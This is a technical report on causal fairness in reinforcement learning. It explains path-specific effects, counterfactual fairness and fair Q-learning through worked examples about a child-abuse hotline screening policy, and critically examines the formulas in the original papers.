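# Causal Fairness in Reinforcement Learning: Fair Q-Learning and Related Methods

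## Policies, causal effects and fairness: the concepts needed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision can change the situation in which the next one arises. An algorithm learns a policy, a rule that maps what the decision-maker knows about a case to an action or to probabilities of actions. A good policy achieves a high reward, such as more patients recovering or fewer borrowers defaulting. Causal fairness restricts how the policy may achieve that reward. A sensitive attribute such as race, sex or ethnicity may not influence the decisions or their results, or may influence them only through factors that somebody has judged legitimate. Influence here means a causal effect, so the subject draws on causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would have happened under different circumstances.

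*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) joined the two fields. Its motivating example is a hotline for child abuse and neglect that receives many thousands of calls a year. For each call, a screener uses a calculated risk estimate to help decide whether to send a caseworker to the family. The estimate may draw on race, gender, public assistance, prison history and recorded drug use. Some of these factors do predict harm to children. The worry is that race also affects which families the agency investigates, and which children it later takes away, in ways that few people would defend.

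Throughout this report, G is the sensitive attribute, X the covariates or state of a case, M a mediator (a variable through which one variable affects another), A the action, Y the outcome, R the reward and U the noise (unrecorded causes). In the hotline example, A = 1 means a visit and A = 0 means no visit. Y summarizes whether child protective services later separate the child from the family and whether the child is later hospitalized.

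### Policies and logged data

The decision to visit is often only the first of several. After the caseworker reports back, the agency closes the case, offers support or visits again. Physicians treating a chronic illness also make decisions in stages, and much of the relevant theory comes from medical statistics, where a multi-stage policy is called a dynamic treatment regime. It consists of one decision rule per stage, and each rule uses the whole history up to that stage.

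In online learning, an algorithm tries actions and revises its policy as results come in. An agency can hardly ignore calls at random to see which children come to harm, so it has to use batch learning, in which the algorithm learns only from past records (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005, *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*). A logged policy, here the habits of past screeners, produced those records. They show what happened after the action the screener chose, but not what would have happened after the other one.

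Statisticians write Y(a) for the potential outcome: the outcome a case would have had under action a, whatever the action really was. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, list the assumptions that connect potential outcomes to records:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome equals the potential outcome under the action that the family in fact received.
- No interference: the action in one case does not affect the outcome in another. Vaccination against an infectious disease breaks this assumption.
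- Positivity: for every kind of history in the data, the logged policy chose each available action at least some of the time.
- No unmeasured confounding: among cases with the same recorded history, the choice of action is unrelated to the potential outcomes.

The last assumption fails if screeners react to a caller's tone of voice, the tone is related to the danger to the child, and the database does not record it. A trial that randomises the action at every stage satisfies the assumption by design. Nobody can verify it from observational records, as Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2012) point out in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*.

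### The Q-function and the backward recursion

The Q-function gives the expected outcome of taking a certain action now and acting optimally afterwards. With K stages, and H_k for the history available at stage k, the calculation starts at the end:

Q_K(h, a) = E[Y | H_K = h, A_K = a]

V_K(h) = the largest value of Q_K(h, a) over all actions a

It then moves back one stage at a time, for k = K−1 down to 1:

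Q_k(h, a) = E[V_{k+1}(H_{k+1}) | H_k = h, A_k = a]

V_k(h) = the largest value of Q_k(h, a) over all actions a

At each stage, the optimal policy takes the action with the largest Q-value. Under the four assumptions, every expectation here is an ordinary average over records, so regression can estimate it.

An invented example shows why the calculation starts from the last stage. Suppose the agency learns of a problem in half of cases if it visits and in a tenth if it doesn't. At the second stage, it either closes the case or offers support. If it knows of a problem, the expected outcome is 0.3 for closing and 0.9 for support; if it knows of none, both yield 0.6. The best second-stage values are therefore 0.9 and 0.6. A visit has a value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, and no visit has a value of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63. If the agency closed every case, these values would be 0.45 and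 0.57, and visits would look harmful only because the agency failed to offer support when it knew of a problem.

The recursion is simple but easy to misapply. Wang and Tom show that even when the last-stage Q-function is linear, taking the maximum makes the previous stage's Q-function nonlinear, so a linear regression fits poorly there. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) works through an example with first-stage confounding, in which the ordinary recursion returns a number that need not be the policy's true value. Nabi and colleagues point out that the recursion is valid only if each regression conditions on the entire history. If the analyst leaves out M, and M affects both the action and the outcome, then M becomes a confounder. This requirement matters for fairness because the use of G and M is in dispute, which is a reason to leave them out.

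When there is no fixed last stage, fitted Q iteration takes over. Ernst and colleagues gave the algorithm this name, building on earlier work. It needs records of the form (state x, action a, reward r, next state x′) and any regression method:

1. Start with a Q-function equal to zero everywhere.
2. For each record compute the target r + γ × (the largest current Q-value available in x′). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
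3. Regress the targets on the pairs (x, a). The fitted function is the new Q-function.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then choose in every state the action with the largest Q.

After the first round the function approximates the immediate reward, after the second the best two-step return, and so on. Convergence depends on the regression method. Methods that predict a weighted average of past targets, such as nearest-neighbour averaging, guarantee convergence if the weights stay the same from round to round. To help choose the number of rounds, Ernst and colleagues cite a bound on the loss from stopping after N rounds, 2γ^N B/(1−γ)², where B is the largest possible reward. This bound does not include estimation error. With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, we calculate that 73 rounds bring it below 0.1.

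### Causal graphs and confounding

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another, with no loops. In the hotline graph, arrows run from G to M, A and Y, from M to A and Y, and from A to Y. The covariates X may affect all four. A mediator lies on a directed path between cause and effect. A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other.

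How far confounding can mislead a test for discrimination is clear from a hypothetical case that Nabi and Shpitser (2017) constructed in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*. The sensitive attribute is a prior conviction, and gender is the confounder. Half the applicants are men, of whom 99% have a conviction, against 1% of the women. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without, 1% of women with one and 5% of women without. In the raw data people with convictions get hired slightly more often, at 5.95% against 5.15%, and any test that compares these rates will find nothing wrong. The remedy is the adjustment formula, which averages over the confounder as it occurs in the whole population:

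P(Y(g) = y) = Σ_x P(Y = y | G = g, X = x) P(X = x)

Adjusting for confounders gives hiring rates of 3.5% with a conviction and 12.5% without. These are the rates we would see in an experiment that assigned convictions at random, if one were possible. Adjustment works only for confounders recorded in the data.

### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Often only part of the causal effect is objectionable. A US federal appeals court held in 1996 that the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the ...". *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) expresses that question as a formula.

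Take the hotline again, with invented figures and no covariates. Let M = 1 if the agency has an earlier report about the family on file. In group 0 the probability of such a report is 0.3, in group 1 it is 0.6. The screener sends a caseworker with probability 0.1 + 0.4M + 0.1G. Now let the attribute take one value where it acts on the screener directly and another where it acts on the family's file:

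| Attribute as it acts on the screener | Attribute as it acts on the file | Probability of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.44 |

The total effect of belonging to group 1 is 0.44 − 0.22 = 0.22. The direct effect is 0.32 − 0.22 = 0.10, and the effect through M is the remaining 0.44 − 0.32 = 0.12.

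The two middle rows describe nested counterfactuals. Y(g, M(g′)) is the value Y would take if the attribute were g while M had the value it would have had under g′. In the hotline example, Y is the visit A. The direct effect is E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)], the indirect effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))], and the two add up to the total effect. Pearl defines the indirect effect with the attribute held at 0 instead of 1, as E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)], which here also gives 0.12. The two definitions give different values when G and M interact. If the screener's rule had an extra term 0.2GM, the total effect would be 0.34 and the direct effect 0.16; the indirect effect would be 0.18 by the first definition and 0.12 by Pearl's. Anyone who sets a fairness constraint on "the indirect effect" therefore has to specify which definition they are using.

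The table also shows why omitting the attribute is not enough. Deleting G from the screener's rule changes the visit probability to 0.1 + 0.4M, which averages 0.22 in group 0 and 0.34 in group 1. This removes the direct effect of 0.10 but leaves the indirect effect of 0.12. Pearl made the same point about hiring: if the law forbids employers to ask about gender and nothing else reveals it, the indirect effect remains. In practice the gap can be somewhat larger. If an agency drops G from its database and fits a new rule to past decisions, M serves as a proxy for G. With groups of equal size, we calculate a gap of about 0.129, so about a tenth of the direct effect returns.

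Whether the remaining gap is unfair depends on why the files differ. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of an unfair gap. It cites research finding that Hispanic Americans are more sensitive to pain than others but often report fewer pain conditions, for cultural reasons. A program that used reported pain to decide who gets a limited number of calls with a counsellor would underserve them, even if it had no data on ethnicity.

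With several mediators there are more paths to sort. A path-specific effect is the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen paths: on those paths the attribute takes the value g, on all others the baseline value g′. For the hotline Nabi and colleagues regard the path G → A as impermissible, and G → M → A as perhaps permissible if M consists of things that really predict abuse. They would also forbid the direct path from race to family separation and the path through the screener's decision. The effect of race on Y along those two is

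E[Y(g, A(g, M(g′)), M(g′))] − E[Y(g′)]

Nabi and Shpitser argue that discrimination is the presence of an effect of a sensitive attribute on the outcome along disallowed causal paths, and that which paths are disallowed depends on the domain. Rejecting applicants because of a fitness test may be fair for construction work but unfair for accounting. To make a model fair, they replace the observed data distribution with a "fair-world" distribution, the closest one in which the forbidden effects vanish.

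To estimate any of this, an analyst has to express the nested counterfactual in terms of observable quantities. For one mediator the so-called mediation formula does it:

direct effect = Σ_{x,m} (E[Y | g, m, x] − E[Y | g′, m, x]) P(m | g′, x) P(x)

In the hotline example this is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.10, as before. The formula holds only if there is no unmeasured confounding and Y(g, m) is independent of M(g′) given the covariates. The second assumption relates one person's responses in two incompatible worlds, so no ordinary experiment can check it. As Pearl notes (crediting the statisticians James Robins and Sander Greenland), that would require testing the same people under both conditions. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) discusses substitutes that statisticians have developed for this reason.

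The difficulty is worse for some paths. Suppose G affects M₁, M₁ affects M₂, and both M₁ and M₂ affect the decision A, but only the path G → M₁ → M₂ → A is of interest. M₁ must then take the value it would have after the change in G where it feeds into M₂, and the value it would have without that change where it feeds into A. Pearl shows that even complete data on a system without hidden confounders do not determine this effect. Nabi and Shpitser conclude that when the data do not determine the discriminatory effect, the discrimination cannot be removed without further assumptions, and that an improvised correction is worse than admitting failure.

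### Counterfactual fairness

Path-specific effects are averages over a population. An average of zero is compatible with a rule that wrongs half the people in a group and favours the other half. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore proposed a condition on the individual: a person's decision should have the same distribution had their sensitive attribute been different. In symbols, for a person with attribute g and other features x (mediators included), for every action a and every alternative value g′,

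P(A(g) = a | X = x, G = g) = P(A(g′) = a | X = x, G = g)

Both sides condition on the same person as observed. The condition makes sense only within a structural causal model, which contains an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes and its noise U. Given such a model, three steps yield the right-hand side:

1. Infer the noise: work out which values of U are compatible with what one has observed about the person.
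2. Change the attribute: set G to g′ and leave the other equations as they are.
3. Predict: run the equations forward with the inferred noise.

Suppose U is uniform between 0 and 1, and a family has an earlier report on file whenever U is below 0.3 + 0.3G, which reproduces the report probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. If a family in group 1 has a report, its U is below 0.6. Setting G to 0 lowers the threshold to 0.3, and half of the family's possible values of U fall below that. The family would therefore have had a report with probability 0.5 and received a visit with probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30. Its actual probability of a visit is 0.60, so the screener's rule is not counterfactually fair. Removing the G term from the rule lowers the actual probability to 0.50, but the counterfactual probability is still 0.30, so the rule still fails.

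In an example from Kusner and colleagues, omitting the protected attribute creates unfairness where there was none. An insurer wants to predict accidents Y, which depend only on a driver's aggressiveness U. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one ethnic group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a linear version, X = αG + βU and Y = γU, where X is the preference for red and G is group membership. A regression of Y on X alone predicts more accidents for the group because its members prefer red cars. A regression on both X and G gives (γ/β)(X − αG), which equals γU and so does not depend on G. The fair predictor needs G to subtract its influence on X. This result depends on the causal graph, and if G or X also affects accidents directly, the same regression on both variables is no longer fair.

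Any function of variables that G does not affect is counterfactually fair. Few such variables exist when G is race or sex, so Kusner and colleagues mostly work with estimates of the noise. They tested this approach on survey data covering 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades. The fair predictors were slightly less accurate. The root mean square error was 0.873 with all features, including race and sex, and 0.894 without those two. It was 0.918 for a fair predictor built on the residuals from regressing the scores on race and sex, and 0.929 for one built on an inferred variable called "knowledge". They checked fairness using data simulated from their own causal model, so the check cannot show that the predictors are fair if the model is wrong.

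The basic condition blocks every path from G to the decision, including those that Nabi and colleagues would allow. Kusner and colleagues also define a path-dependent version, in which features that are not on the unfair paths keep their actual values. In their example, women apply more often to a university's competitive courses, and the admissions rule may use the choice of course if one regards that choice as the applicant's own.

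The more serious problem is that no possible evidence can fully determine the structural equations. The hotline model could instead give each family two independent noise terms, one deciding whether it would have a report in group 0 and the other whether it would in group 1. The probabilities 0.3 and 0.6 would stay the same, and no experiment could distinguish the two models. But the report on file would then give no information about the family's counterfactual file, and the counterfactual probability of a visit would fall from 0.30 to 0.22. Kusner and colleagues concede this in general terms and call such assumptions conjectures, open to revision.

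It also affects how the causal definitions relate to two older, purely statistical ones. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group, whatever the reasons for a difference, so it would reject the hotline rule even after the direct effect was gone. Equal opportunity requires equal rates of positive decisions among people whose true outcome is positive, such as qualified applicants, and accepts the recorded outcome as given, even where past discrimination helped produce it.

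Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the causal apparatus adds little because every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), one of the original proponents of counterfactual fairness, rejects this equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He takes a feature X that is normally distributed in each group and standardises it by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The resulting score has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. Whether a given person would have had the same score in the other group depends on the correlation between that person's two potential values of X, which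 cannot be estimated from data. This kind of parity implies counterfactual fairness only when the two values determine each other exactly, as in the red-car model. Silva's counterexample seems to refute the general claim. It also means that certifying a decision rule as counterfactually fair relies on an assumption about individuals that the data cannot support.

### Fairness in reinforcement learning without causes

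*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first definition of fairness made for reinforcement learning, which did not use causal effects. The motivating example was hiring, where today's choice of recruits changes the future workforce and applicant pool. The definition requires that in any state x, the algorithm choose action a with higher probability than action a′ only if Q(x, a) is greater than Q(x, a′). Because Q measures long-term reward, a firm may sacrifice productivity now for a better workforce later. The condition applies at every step of learning, because an algorithm can treat people badly while it is still learning.

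Learning under this condition can take a very large number of steps. Suppose n states are arranged in a row, with one action leading a step forward and the other back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give either 0.5 or 1. Until the algorithm has seen the last state, it cannot know whether going forward is better, so it must choose the two actions with equal probability to be fair. It reaches the last state only by choosing forward many times in a row. The expected number of steps grows like 2^n, which is about a billion for 30 states. Jabbari and colleagues therefore relax the condition and forbid only favouring an action that is worse by more than a set margin. Their algorithm for the relaxed version, Fair-E³, needs a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in 1/(1−γ), and they prove that the exponential dependence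 is unavoidable.

Jabbari and colleagues call their fairness requirement minimal. It allows an algorithm to choose group A whenever A is the better choice and to toss a coin whenever B is. The definition includes no sensitive attribute or causal graph, and it takes the reward as given. Nabi and colleagues distinguish prospective bias, which a new decision rule introduces or perpetuates, from retrospective bias, which is already in the data, and they say that Jabbari and colleagues address only the prospective kind. For example, suppose an agency must choose which of two families to visit, and counts a visit as a success if its staff then remove a child. If staff remove children from group 1 more readily than from group 0 on the same evidence, visits to group 1 have the higher Q-value, and a policy that always prefers them satisfies the definition.

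## How fair Q-learning works

The skewed removals in the two-family example are a case of retrospective bias. Nabi and colleagues explain that prospective bias arises when the new rule itself depends improperly on G.

Curing one bias leaves the other. An agency that deletes G from its rule still trains that rule on removals that depended on race. An agency that corrects the removals may still end up with a rule that uses race as a predictor. Confounding and badly specified statistical models cause further errors, as in any study of past records. Fair Q-learning tries to deal with all of these together, in five steps:

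1. Take a list of forbidden causal paths from policymakers, lawyers or the public, and express the effect along those paths in terms of observable quantities.
2. Fit models of G and M to the records under the constraint that the estimated forbidden effects are zero, or nearly so.
3. Learn ordinary Q-functions from the records, using the full history with G and M in it.
4. Remove G and M from the Q-functions by averaging over the models from step 2, or replace them with random draws from those models.
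5. At each stage, choose the action with the largest modified Q-value.

### The nearest fair world

Let p be the distribution that produced the records, covering X, G, M, the actions and the outcomes. The method replaces p with a fair-world distribution p*, an idea it takes from Nabi and Shpitser. With PSE_j for the j-th forbidden path-specific effect, p* is the distribution q that solves

minimise D_KL(p‖q) subject to ε_j⁻ ≤ PSE_j(q) ≤ ε_j⁺ for every j

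where D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_z p(z) log(p(z)/q(z)) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and becomes large when q gives a low probability to cases that are common under p. The bounds ε_j⁻ and ε_j⁺ say how much of the effect is tolerable, and in practice both are usually zero. A great many distributions satisfy such constraints, among them one in which the agency never visits anybody. Minimising the divergence picks out the one that departs least from the records.

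The definition works only if the forbidden effects can be computed from the data. Where a hidden confounder prevents this, Nabi and Shpitser see three options. The analyst can measure the confounder or a good proxy for it. Failing that, the analyst can constrain a larger set of paths whose joint effect can be computed. This limits discrimination only if the joint effect is at least as large as the forbidden one, for instance because all the paths affect the outcome in the same direction. The last resort is to work with bounds on the unknown effect. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal by Zhang, Wu and Wu to remove arrows from the graph until the effect can be computed. They consider this "redefining success", because the altered graph no longer describes the problem.

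An analyst has N records and not p itself. The finite-sample version therefore chooses a statistical model with parameters α and solves a constrained maximum likelihood problem:

maximise L(data; α) subject to ε_j⁻ ≤ (estimate of PSE_j) ≤ ε_j⁺ for every j

The two problems correspond because D_KL(p‖q) equals Σ p log p − Σ p log q. The first sum does not depend on q, and the second is the average log-likelihood under q of a very large sample from p. Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises the divergence.

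The constrained problem is trivial in a linear regression of Y on G, M and X without interactions. The direct effect of G is its coefficient, and setting that to zero is the same as dropping G from the regression. Other cases are much harder. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, point out that likelihoods are not convex in general and that the constraints are complicated nonlinear functions, so optimisation software can settle on a poor solution. They rewrite the likelihood so that the forbidden effect is one of its parameters. The analyst then sets that parameter to zero and fits the rest with standard software. They had called this an open problem outside linear models in their earlier paper on policies. The new method covers a wide class of path-specific effects, but for prediction, not policies. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific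 Effect Constraints* (2024) also deals with prediction and adopts the same definition of unfairness.

### Estimating the forbidden effects

The causal graph for a problem with K decisions orders the variables as X, G, M, A_1, Y_1, …, A_K, Y_K, and each variable may affect all later ones. Here Y_k is what the agency learns between decision k and the next, and Y without an index is the final outcome. Effects of G that pass first through M are permissible. All other effects of G on an action or on the outcome are forbidden, including those that reach the outcome through the screener's decision. This gives K + 1 constraints, one for the outcome and one for each action:

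PSE_Y = E[Y(g, M(g′))] − E[Y(g′)]

PSE_{A_k} = E[A_k(g, M(g′))] − E[A_k(g′)]

For a binary attribute, Nabi and colleagues estimate these effects by inverse probability weighting, which takes a weighted average of the records so that one group comes to resemble another population. With I(·) equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the weight of record n is

w_n = I(G_n = g)/p(G_n | X_n) × p(M_n | g′, X_n)/p(M_n | g, X_n) − I(G_n = g′)/p(G_n | X_n)

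and the estimates are

estimate of PSE_Y = (1/N) Σ_n w_n Y_n

estimate of PSE_{A_k} = (1/N) Σ_n w_n A_{k,n}

Dividing by p(G_n | X_n) gives each group the same mix of covariates as the whole population. The ratio of the two probabilities of M then reweights the members of group g so that their mediators are distributed as they would be under g′.

In the hotline example, an earlier report is on file for 60% of families in group 1 and 30% of those in group 0. Group 1 families with a report get the weight 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and those without one get 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The screener visits them with probability 0.6 if they have a report and 0.2 if they don't, so the weighted visit rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.75 × 0.2 = 0.32. Subtracting the 0.22 for group 0 leaves 0.10, the direct effect found earlier. When new mediators M_1, …, M_K appear before every decision, a product of such ratios replaces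 the single ratio.

These estimates are reliable in large samples if the models of G and M are correct and both groups occur at every value of X. They become unstable when a mediator value is common in one group and rare in the other. If 30% of group 0 but 1% of group 1 have a certain kind of file, each such record from group 1 gets a ratio of 30.

Nabi and Shpitser describe two other estimators. One inserts fitted models of Y and M into the mediation formula. The other uses models of G, M and Y and remains valid if any two of them are correct. The weighted estimator needs no model of Y, which helps when the analyst has tuned the outcome model for predictive accuracy. Such a model may be wrong in ways that distort the estimated effect, and constraining a distorted estimate does not remove the discrimination.

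### Which models the method changes

The graph lets us write the joint distribution as a product:

p(X) p(G | X) p(M | G, X) × Π_k p(A_k | H_k) p(Y_k | A_k, H_k)

Fair Q-learning changes only p(G | X) and p(M | G, X). It leaves the decision models p(A_k | H_k) free because the agency is about to choose them, and constraining them would shrink the set of policies it can search. It also leaves the outcome models free because courts, hospitals and the families themselves determine what follows a visit, and the agency cannot change how they respond. This division is possible because the weighted estimators contain models of only G and M. According to a theorem in the paper, the forbidden effects then stay at zero under any policy.

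Constraining more models allows more of the joint distribution to change. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* proves that this can bring p* closer to p, and never moves it farther away, because there are more ways to satisfy the constraint. The drawback is that the new rule cannot use a new person's value of any variable whose model has changed. Nabi and colleagues could have constrained the model of Y instead of the model of G, but they say that such alternatives typically come without a guarantee.

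Changing the mediator's distribution can remove a direct effect without changing the screener's rule. Suppose the screener visits 10% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 when there is no earlier report, but 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 when there is one. If 30% of group 0 have reports, the direct effect is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the model of M instead assigns reports to half of group 0, the effect is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0, because the screener's two opposite biases cancel on average.

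In the original hotline example they cannot cancel. The screener visits group 1 ten percentage points more often whether or not there is a report, so the direct effect is 0.10 for every distribution of M and does not depend on the distribution of G. The constrained optimisation may still give an estimated effect of zero. By our calculation, with groups of equal size, this happens when the modelled share of group 1 rises from 0.5 to about 0.593, because the first part of the weighted estimate then falls from 0.32 to 0.27 and the second rises from 0.22 to 0.27. The weights no longer fit the records, and the screener still discriminates. An analyst who uses the method should therefore recompute the forbidden effects within the fitted fair-world distribution instead of relying on the optimiser's estimate.

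### New cases come from the unfair world

New calls to the hotline are drawn from p, not p*, so a guarantee that holds for draws from p* does not carry over to them. Nabi and Shpitser compare this with covariate shift, in which a model is applied to cases distributed differently from those it was built for. They criticise Zhang, Wu and Wu on the same point, for repairing the training data but then classifying new people without adjusting their data.

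The rule therefore cannot use a new family's G and M, because their distributions differ between the two worlds. The agency also cannot uniquely determine which file a particular family would have had in the fair world. Nabi and colleagues offer two remedies. With averaging, the rule averages over every possible pair (m, g), weighted by p*(m, g | X). With resampling, the agency draws G* from p*(G | X) and M* from p*(M | G*, X), then treats the drawn values as the family's own.

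Both remedies discard considerable information. At the first decision, a rule based on averaging treats all families with the same X alike, even if one has a long history of reports and another has none. The path from G through M to the decision was permissible, and the agency may have had good reasons to consult the file, but the deployed rule blocks this path along with the forbidden ones. Nabi and Shpitser consider some loss of information unavoidable because, in these problems, using the information as effectively as possible is discriminatory. That seems right for G but is less convincing for a mediator that everybody agrees is legitimate.

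The two remedies lose different amounts. Suppose a visit raises the outcome by 2 for families with M = 1 and lowers it by 1 for families with M = 0, and each kind makes up half of the families in both worlds. If the agency uses M, it visits only the families with M = 1, for an average gain of 1. Under averaging, the expected effect of a visit is 0.5, so the agency visits everyone and gains 0.5. Under resampling, the agency visits a random half of the families and gains only 0.25. Resampling also treats identical families differently at random, which may be hard to defend to them.

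An analyst can keep the discarded information when the task is prediction. In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi and colleagues fit the constrained model to old records and new cases together, treating the new cases' outcomes as missing values. This avoids what they call inefficient averaging, but if new cases arrive one at a time, the analyst has to refit the model for each one.

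### The modified Q-function

The final rule may not use G and M, but the regressions must, because M would otherwise become a confounder. The analyst therefore first learns Q_k by the ordinary backward recursion, with the full history H_k, and only then averages over G and M. Writing H_k⁻ for the history without G and M, the paper defines

Q*_k(H_k⁻, A_k) = (1/C) Σ_{m,g} Q_k(H_k, A_k) × Π_{i=1}^{k} p(A_i | H_i⁻, m, g) × Π_{i=2}^{k−1} p(M_i | A_i, H_i⁻, m, g) × p*(m, g | X)

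where C is the sum of the same weights without Q_k, so that the weights add up to 1. The fair policy chooses the action with the largest Q*_k. The last factor is the fair-world distribution of mediator and attribute. The factors before it adjust that distribution for what has happened since, including any later mediators M_i.

The first product appears to contain a mistake. It runs up to i = k, so it includes the probability that the logged policy would choose the very action under evaluation. Nabi and colleagues use different index letters in another version of the text, but there too the product runs up to the current stage. At the first stage, the formula becomes

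Q*_1(x, a) = Σ_{m,g} Q_1(x, m, g, a) p(a | x, m, g) p*(m, g | x) / Σ_{m,g} p(a | x, m, g) p*(m, g | x)

This is the average outcome, in the fair world, among the cases that the logged policy would have given action a. It differs from the average outcome if everyone received a. Nabi and colleagues warn just before the formula that the two are unequal once M and G are missing from the history.

We constructed a small example to show how much this can matter. Let M be 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each, and let Y = 10(1 − M) + A, so that treatment (A = 1) adds 1 to everyone's outcome. The logged policy treats people with M = 1, whose outcomes are low with or without treatment, with probability 0.9, and people with M = 0 with probability 0.1. There are no covariates, and G plays no role.

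| Method | Action | Weight on M = 1 | Weight on M = 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Treat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6 |
| Plain averaging | Do not treat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Printed weights | Treat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 |
| Printed weights | Do not treat | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

With plain averaging, the method recommends treatment and estimates its benefit exactly. With the printed weights, it recommends treating nobody, because the weighted comparison is mostly between badly-off people who received treatment and well-off people who did not. This brings back the confounding that the full-history regression had removed. Stopping the product at k − 1 corrects the error at the first stage. The error is harmless if the logged policy did not depend on M or G among people with otherwise identical recorded histories,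 as in a randomised trial, because the factor then cancels. The paper's experiments used averaging, and Nabi and colleagues do not specify whether their code applied the weights as printed.

With several stages, two more adjustments seem necessary. First, the probability of M should take earlier results into account. Suppose M is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an intermediate result Y_1 is positive in 80% of cases with M = 1 and in 20% of cases with M = 0. After a positive result, the probability that M = 1 is 0.8. In a two-stage problem, the printed formula has no factor for Y_1, so it would leave the probability at 0.5 if the logged actions did not depend on M. If the second action gains 1 when M = 0 and loses 0.5 when M = 1, weights of 0.5 give an expected gain of 0.25, while the correct weights give an expected loss of 0.2. Second, the formula should include factors for past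 actions only if the logged policy took those actions. If the new rule chose them without reading M or G, they provide no further evidence about either.

The second adjustment concerns the order of maximising and averaging. The ordinary recursion values each action as if later decisions will be the best possible given the full history, including G and M, which the fair policy cannot use. Suppose a visit has a reward of −2 and allows the agency to offer support, which is worth +10 if M = 1 and −10 if M = 0, each with probability 0.5. If support could be offered only when M = 1, it would add 5 on average, so the ordinary recursion values the visit at 5 − 2 = 3. Under the fair policy, the offer cannot depend on M, so support adds nothing on average and the visit is worth −2. To avoid this overestimate, the analyst can pass back the value of the action that the fair rule would choose at the later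 stage, instead of the maximum.

### Fair value search and fair g-estimation

The same treatment of G and M carries over to two other ways of learning a policy from records. Value search looks for the best policy within a restricted class, such as simple scoring rules that a caseworker could apply by hand. To estimate the value of a rule f, it uses the records in which the logged actions agree with f and weights them by how unlikely those actions were:

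value of f = average over all records of Y × Π_k I(A_k = f_k(H_k)) / p(A_k | H_k)

In the example above, the rule "treat everyone" gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 1/0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 11/0.1 = 6, which is the correct value. The first fair version computes the weighted average separately for each combination of m, g and x, then averages the results using p*. The second version replaces each record with several copies, each with its own draws M* and G* from the constrained models. In both versions, the resulting rule receives M* and G* instead of the person's own values.

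Nabi and colleagues describe replacing m and g in each copy but not what to do with the recorded action and outcome. If these stay unchanged, a copy combines an outcome that arose under one value of M with a weight that belongs to another. In our example, the rule "treat nobody" would then have an estimated value of 4.5 × (0.5/0.1 + 0.5/0.9) = 25, although no outcome exceeds 11. To avoid this, the analyst can draw new actions and outcomes for each copy from fitted models, or use the first version. Resampling in Q-learning can cause a similar problem, which the analyst can avoid by fitting the Q-functions to the recorded values of G and M before inserting the random draws.

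G-estimation uses the fact that choosing an action requires only differences between actions. Wang and Tom split the Q-function for a binary action into A × C(H) + b(H), where C is the contrast between acting and not acting, and b is what would happen without the action. Only C matters for the decision. G-estimation models this difference directly, as a "blip" function with parameters ψ:

γ_k(H_k, a; ψ) = E[Y(past actions, a, optimal later actions) − Y(past actions, 0, optimal later actions) | H_k]

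To find ψ, the analyst adjusts each recorded outcome by subtracting the blip of the action taken at stage k and adding, for every later stage, what the optimal action would have gained over the recorded one. With the right ψ, the adjusted outcome equals, on average, the outcome that would have followed action 0 at stage k and optimal actions afterwards. If there is no unmeasured confounding, this adjusted outcome is unrelated to the recorded action at stage k among cases with the same history. Solving the estimating equation gives the ψ for which this holds in the data.

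Fair g-estimation solves this equation with draws from the constrained models in place of the recorded G and M, so the same care with actions and outcomes is necessary. It then averages the blip:

γ*_k(H_k⁻, a; ψ) = Σ_{m,g} γ_k(H_k, a; ψ) p*(m | g, X) p*(g | X)

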